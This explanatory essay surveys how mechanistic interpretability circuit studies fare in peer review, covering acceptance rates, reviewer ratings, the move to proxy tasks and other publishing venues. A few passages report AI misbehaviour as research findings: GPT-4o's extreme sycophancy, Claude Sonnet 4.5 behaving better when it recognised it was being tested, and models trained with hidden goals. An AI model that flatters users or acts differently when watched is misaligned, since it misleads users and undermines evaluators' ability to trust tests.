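Potts acknowledges that, as far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to diagnose or fix GPT-4o when it became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed them by changing its training and instructions. If he were responsible for assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term.

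Potts still wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", but he recommends deeper theory, more analysis of phenomena that people care about, more concrete improvements to models, and less dependence on safety as a motivation. An IOI-style study does poorly on most of these. Potts describes scepticism among colleagues in general and cites no conference reviews, so his essay is not evidence that reviewers reject circuit papers for lacking applications.

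### The turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now judges its research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track progress towards a larger aim. For example, researchers might train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it.

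The team's main example is research by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

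This is close to the safety success that Potts could not find, but it is not a success for circuit analysis, because the researchers used a single pair of prompts and understood little of what was happening inside the model. Nanda's team also acknowledges that subtracting the difference could have directly caused some of the misbehaviour, though it doubts this.

The team had drawn a similar lesson from SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as reconstruction error, but learned little about whether they were useful until it tried them on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda distinguished true insights from useful ones. An objective test helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but the result may be unimportant unless the test measures progress toward an important goal.

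Some of this advice is unfavorable to circuit studies. The team says that toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, differ so much from the leading models that researchers can end up studying quirks. It doesn't rule out projects on these models, but it holds them to a higher standard.

Other parts are more favourable. For a project meant to provide understanding, the team accepts successful prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. Researchers should be able to state the prediction without interpretability jargon. The team also considers comparisons with other methods crucial for papers about methods, but less so for papers about understanding. However, it wants the understanding to be relevant to safety, which few circuit studies can show.

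### What the critics fear

Some critics worry that researchers will choose only projects with predictable benefits. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both could be right, since the most important discoveries might be unpredictable even if most progress is predictable. But the examples of Newton and Darwin leave out the researchers whose curiosity led nowhere.

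In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that practical tests compare researchers who do the extra work of studying a model's internals with people who simply write a better prompt. If the researchers lose, they abandon the project, even if it was teaching them something about the model. Over time, only research that beats the baselines survives. Yogesh wants researchers to decide whether they are trying to understand a model or improve a result, and to judge the work accordingly.

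This could easily happen at a conference, where a reviewer can check a table of results much faster than an explanation. But Yogesh offers no evidence that it has happened, and Nanda's team explicitly allows predictions as tests of understanding. The objection applies more strongly to reviewers who demand a practical benefit from every paper than to the team's policy.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the team's own examples. Lindsey's experiment on Claude began when he wondered what would happen if he made the model think it was in deployment. Another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is before the researchers found a direction they could test for practical benefits. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking finished results but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda's team accepts his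 approach but thinks it works partly because his group has excellent judgement and early access to new models.

Others defend the original goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to determine what is going on. He also thinks researchers are making good progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. One reader objected that no person could hold a full understanding of such a detailed system in their head. At a NeurIPS workshop that month, Bau (2025) responded to Nanda in *In Defense of Curiosity* by comparing the present moment in interpretability to a 17th-century transformation in Venetian glassmaking on Murano.

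The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. The team also thinks some researchers should do purely curiosity-driven science, though its members disagree about how much to prioritize it. It mainly argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on proxy tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatic side that researchers need to test their ideas against real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

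### Reviewing a sound circuit study with no application

Nanda's team wrote its advice for researchers choosing their next project, especially those who share its goal of making advanced AI safe, whereas a reviewer judges a finished paper. ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper contributes new knowledge of sufficient value to the community, and a paper can do that without an application. A reviewer who rejects a circuit study because they think its authors should have worked on something more practical is taking a side in an unsettled argument about research priorities.

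A reviewer can still decide that a sound study matters too little. Nanda's test of novelty, whether a result should change what other researchers believe, is a good guide. The discovery of backup heads passes this test because it changes how people interpret ablations. A study that finds the usual heads behind a new sentence pattern might have equally strong evidence and still deserve a low score for significance. If its authors disagree, they should say which belief their result changes.

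The lack of an application is a fairer criticism when the authors have promised one. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues mention the use of language models in high-impact settings and write that understanding mechanisms helps people predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations and fix errors. A reviewer could reasonably ask authors who write this to demonstrate one of these benefits, or to spend a few minutes rewording them as long-term hopes.

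Reviewers can also use the pragmatic test for understanding without demanding a practical benefit. They can ask the authors to name a change to the prompt that should break the behaviour and a similar change that should not, then try both. This takes little compute in GPT-2 small, and even if a prediction fails, readers will learn where the explanation stops working.

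## How often are these studies accepted, and where else are they published?

No conference publishes an acceptance rate for circuit case studies. ICLR authors assigned each 2025 submission to one of 21 subject areas, but the closest, "interpretability and explainable AI", also included papers on other topics, such as tracing anomalies in time series to their causes. The remaining evidence, the conferences' overall acceptance rates and one researcher's list of ratings, suggests that circuit papers do about as well as other machine learning papers.

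The overall rates below come from ICLR (2025), NeurIPS and ICLR's 2026 retrospective:

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

The ICLR 2026 rate is a share of all submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers desk rejected (turned down for breaking rules on procedure or content). Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 38.9%. Papers that are not withdrawn have better odds partly because authors tend to withdraw weaker ones. At ICLR 2025, withdrawn papers had an average rating of 4.05, compared with 4.77 for rejected papers, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Statistics*. Anyone calculating an acceptance rate for circuit papers will therefore have to decide whether to count withdrawals.

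### One researcher's list of ICLR 2025 papers

Alice Rigg, who follows interpretability research, searched the ICLR 2025 submissions for ten keywords, including "mechanistic", "interpretability", "feature" and "sparse". Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles and listed the interesting ones in a public spreadsheet, with their ratings and some blunt comments. The list is a personal selection, and it may leave out some toy-model studies because Rigg had not yet searched for "grokking".

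Rigg doesn't say whether the ratings predate the rebuttals, but at least one changed later. The list gives 3, 10, 8, 8 and 10 for a paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, whose final ratings were 3, 8, 10, 10 and 10. The other ratings on the list may be early ones too.

Seventeen of the first 97 papers count as circuit or toy-model studies. For a paper to count, its title or Rigg's comment must mention a circuit, an attention head or a toy model, or its title must name a game, puzzle or mathematical operation that a network performs. The count excludes papers about circuit-finding methods or their theory, papers that propose new kinds of model, papers that Rigg marked as outside interpretability, and papers without ratings.

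| Subject | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that retrieve facts from long texts | 6, 8, 8, 8 | 7.50 |
| Arithmetic in language models | 8, 6, 8, 6, 5 | 6.60 |
| Planning in Sokoban, a box-pushing game | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6.50 |
| Group operations | 5, 6, 8 | 6.33 |
| Attention heads and safety | 6, 8, 3, 8 | 6.25 |
| Induction heads in a toy model | 6, 5, 6, 8, 5 | 6.00 |
| SAE circuits for learning from examples in a prompt | 3, 8, 6, 6 | 5.75 |
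| Looking ahead in chess | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5.50 |
| Modular addition | 3, 8, 3, 6 | 5.00 |
| Search in a toy model | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 4.50 |
| Circuits for using supplied context | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4.50 |
| Heads for learning from examples in a prompt | 8, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 4.40 |
| Circuits in vision models | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4.00 |
| Circuits across prompts and fine-tuning | 3, 3, 8, 1 | 3.75 |
| Circuits for language skills | 3, 5, 3 | 3.67 |
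| Planning in Sokoban (a second study) | 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.50 |
| Solving mazes | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.50 |

The 17 papers average 5.13, with a standard deviation of 1.3 between papers. For all ICLR 2025 submissions, Paper Copilot gives an average of 5.12 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A match this close is partly due to chance, since the average of 17 randomly chosen papers could easily be off by half a point.

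This sample isn't random, and it is biased in both directions. Rigg chose papers that looked interesting, which probably raised the average. If the ratings predate the rebuttals, the comparison is slightly unfair to circuit papers, because Paper Copilot's figures are final and reviewers who change a rating nearly always raise it. The rule also misses some obvious case studies, such as one on how language models retrieve information, which was rated 8, 6, 5 and 6. Adding it would raise the average only to 5.19.

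The eight studies of games, puzzles and artificial tasks have an average rating of 5.10, and the other nine average 5.16. If reviewers routinely marked papers down for studying toy models, the gap should be larger. But a half-point penalty could go unnoticed in a sample this small, and reviewers may have objected to toy models in writing without lowering their ratings.

Rigg made the usual objection to one of these papers, the study of search, calling it "Interesting but still toy and not generalizable". Rigg likes the field, so the objection isn't confined to reviewers who know little about circuits.

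### Reviewers who disagree about the same paper

Ten of the 17 papers had at least one reviewer leaning toward acceptance and another leaning toward rejection. The paper on modular addition returned to the toy problem from the grokking paper and tried to explain the network's MLP. It received scores of 8, 6, 3 and 3. The study of circuits across prompts and fine-tuning received both an 8 and a 1.

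An average score can hide this sort of dispute. The modular addition paper averages 5 and the chess paper 5.5, but the chess paper's reviewers differed by at most one step on the scale. When reviewers split as they did over modular addition, the outcome depends heavily on whose argument the area chair finds more convincing.

### Two studies of a network that plays Sokoban

The two Sokoban papers are unusually comparable. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and planning ahead helps. Both papers build on research by Guez and colleagues, who in 2019 trained a recurrent network (one that carries its internal state from step to step) to play the game. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but it solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra computation steps.

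The lower-rated study is *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). It replicated and extended Guez's analysis of the network's behaviour, and found that the network learns to give itself extra computation steps. An earlier workshop version, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, has more detail on this finding. The network often made redundant moves at the start of a level, and made fewer when the researchers gave it extra steps. The benefit of extra steps appeared early in training, then slowly faded on easier levels only.

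The higher-rated study is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues. They looked inside the network for concepts that would be useful for planning, and report that it uses them to form plans that predict the effects of its actions and influence what it does next. They also found that its planning strongly resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

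Reviewers gave the first paper 5, 3, 3 and 3, and the second 6, 6, 6 and 8. ICLR selected the second for an oral presentation, as it did fewer than 2% of submissions. Orals averaged 7.79 that year, compared with this paper's 6.5, so either the reviewers raised their ratings after the rebuttal or the area chair thought more highly of the paper than they did. The first paper's outcome at ICLR is not publicly confirmed. ICLR probably didn't accept it unless the ratings improved, because it averaged 3.5 and the lowest average for an accepted paper in Paper Copilot's figures is 3.7.

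The two papers may have fared differently because reviewers preferred one that claimed "the first mechanistic evidence" of planning to one presented partly as a replication, but two papers are too few to establish this. They also differed in their writing, their experiments and probably their reviewers, and the NeurIPS experiment showed how often a second committee rejects what the first accepted. The pair does show that a paper about a small game-playing network can receive one of ICLR's highest distinctions. The research groups also differ less than they might appear to, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both papers.

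The lower-rated study shares four authors with a more mechanistic paper that was later accepted at ICLR 2026. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found that a Sokoban network stores its planned moves in particular channels, each of which works like a map of the board. High activity at one spot means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction. They claim only to "partially reverse-engineer" the network, which is more careful than some earlier toy-model papers that used "fully" and "completely".

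### AI-written papers at the field's own workshop

Researchers can also send circuit studies to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which met at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the second meeting drew more than 600 people. Submissions grew from 143 to 320 to 801 over the three meetings. The 2026 meeting had space for only about 200 posters, so the chairs accepted other papers as virtual posters if they met the standard for acceptance.

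By 2026 the chairs, though specialists, sometimes read an abstract three times and still didn't understand what it claimed. They ran every submission and review through Pangram, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They split each text into chunks and flagged any that scored above 0.75.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with one author | 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author led more than one submission | 6% | 19% |
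| Reviews with at least one flagged chunk | Almost none | 50% |
| Reviews flagged in full | Almost none | 17% |

Pangram detects a style of writing, not how anyone did the research. A researcher might run careful experiments and have a chatbot write them up, or rewrite an AI agent's experiments in their own words. Still, the workshop tended to judge papers with more flagged text as lower quality. More than 90% of the spotlight papers had under a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. The chairs desk rejected 59 papers for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references, each after a chair had read it.

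Heavily AI-written papers received an average rating of 3.82 from reviews that Pangram confidently classified as AI-written and 3.08 from those it classified as human. The two groups of reviews covered different papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the ratings in AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four component ratings were also higher.

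This is decent evidence that the AI-written reviews were worse at filtering out weak papers, though it is based on 24 papers and an imperfect detector. The chairs could not separate the effect of the software from that of its users, since someone who has a chatbot write a review may be a careless reviewer anyway. The problem could still affect many decisions. If each of a paper's three reviewers has a 17% chance of submitting a wholly AI-written review, the paper has a 43% chance of getting at least one.

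A careless reviewer can easily miss the weaknesses of a circuit paper because they are often in the choice of ablation or a missing control, which a summary of the paper won't reveal. The main conferences also get careless reviews. For 2026, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-written. It left the judgment to the area chairs because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use a chatbot only to polish the wording.

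### What other outlets ask for

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is much more open to unfinished work than the main conferences. In August 2025 the workshop invited papers of four or nine pages that further the use of a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of what qualified (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). For 2026 it welcomed work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was reviewing. It can take such papers because it is non-archival, meaning that a paper presented there doesn't count as formally published. Authors can therefore get comments from specialists and still submit the paper to a conference.

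BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting networks that process language, publishes proceedings and is older than most circuit research. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first one to November 2018, almost two years before any conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics or its regional chapters had a track for interpretability. Its reviewers are unlikely to need persuading that it is worth knowing how a language model works. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of reviewers at COLM, the language modelling conference that published Miller and colleagues' study of faithfulness scores.

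The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It does not require a paper to have a large impact, so it suits a sound study of one small model better than a conference that rates significance. Its criteria also allow for replications, which Nanda thinks conference reviewers undervalue. TMLR has also seen a surge in submissions, with single-author submissions up 13-fold in a year, and has announced quotas in response. Someone who only submits papers alone can submit at most two a year.

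Researchers can also post their work on online forums without peer review. Forum posts can include speculation, failed experiments and lessons for other researchers, and readers can reply within hours. Forums still have rules. LessWrong, where many interpretability researchers post, automatically rejected a post about a circuit-finding toolkit demonstrated on the sentence about Mary and John. It cited a ban on text written or edited by a language model.

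Anthropic publishes much of its circuit research on its own website, Transformer Circuits. Its researchers can make a paper as long as they like, add interactive diagrams and publish when they are ready. They also choose what to release, and no outside reviewer can require another control experiment before publication.

### The path of one circuit paper

*Copy Suppression* probably went from an unsuccessful conference submission to a specialist workshop. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to explain everything that one attention head in GPT-2 small does. They found that if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may raise the score of "love" because it has just appeared. The head lowers it again, which helps "war" get the highest score.

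This account explains an estimated 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains the IOI circuit's negative name movers, since "Mary" has already appeared in the sentence when the model has to predict it.

The public record of the paper runs as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The authors post a preprint, marked as under review |
| Around the same time | A co-author writes that they have submitted it to ICLR |
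| 2023 | NeurIPS lists the paper on its website |
| November 2024 | BlackboxNLP publishes the paper under a new title |

The co-author's remark is in a blog post, *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*. The *Copy Suppression* entry on NeurIPS's website was presumably for a workshop, since authors can't normally submit a paper to ICLR if the main NeurIPS conference has already accepted it. ICLR probably rejected the paper, or the authors withdrew it, since they would have had little reason to publish in BlackboxNLP's proceedings if ICLR had accepted it. There is no decision note to confirm either.

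The paper's first title referred to "an Attention Head". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) changed this to "a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads", and their abstract now opens with the algorithm instead of a single head in GPT-2 small. They may have made the change because someone told them that one head in one model was too narrow, but they could also have made it unprompted. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a forum post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing that accompanied the preprint, had already reported that a second head in GPT-2 small does the same thing to a lesser extent.

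Other researchers used the paper's finding in the meantime, although a conference may have rejected the paper. Tigges and colleagues looked for copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* (TMLR, 2025) tested the idea on prompts that contradict what a model has learned. It found that heads which favour the true answer seem to do so by suppressing copies in general, which supports the original account.

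### Is it worth submitting to a conference at all?

In early 2023, critics started a debate among researchers by saying that Redwood Research, where the IOI paper originated, should publish more in academic venues. They estimated that turning a rough draft into a conference paper takes 10–20% of a project's time and often makes the results considerably clearer and more rigorous. In their experience, pointless work, such as reformatting or running an experiment only to satisfy one reviewer, took no more than 5%.

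Nanda replied that the real downside was larger. He supported putting effort into clear writing and good evidence, but said researchers can do both without submitting. He thought the main harm comes from fitting the results and the story to what reviewers look for, which in his view has little to do with good interpretability research. The harm is especially great, he said, if researchers start choosing projects because they would make good conference papers. He and his coauthors did their grokking research before deciding to submit it, which he considered much less harmful, though he was sad that "progress measures" ended up in the title. He thought Anthropic was probably right not to seek conference publication.

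He also pointed to Distill, an online journal that published unusually polished interpretability articles. He thought its papers were better than conference papers, but that it had basically failed to influence academic researchers. This is as much an argument for conferences as against them, because it suggests that people who read only the usual venues can miss good work published elsewhere.

The critics are more convincing about rigour, at least for the IOI paper, where an anonymous reviewer found a wrong definition that the authors had missed. Researchers can ask colleagues for criticism instead, but colleagues often share their assumptions and can't withhold acceptance until the authors respond. Nanda's worry about distorted projects is harder to check, since nobody sees the studies that researchers decided not to do. The strongest practical argument for his side is delay. More than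 a year passed between the *Copy Suppression* preprint and its formal publication, which is a long time in a fast-changing field.

The choice also depends on who the authors are. Anthropic's researchers already have a large audience, so they lose little by publishing on their own site. A student without a well-known supervisor may need an acceptance to get noticed or hired. Most authors don't have to choose, because ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML all allow preprints. *Copy Suppression* appeared as a preprint and in a forum summary while it was under review, so other researchers could use the result right away and the paper could still benefit from formal criticism.
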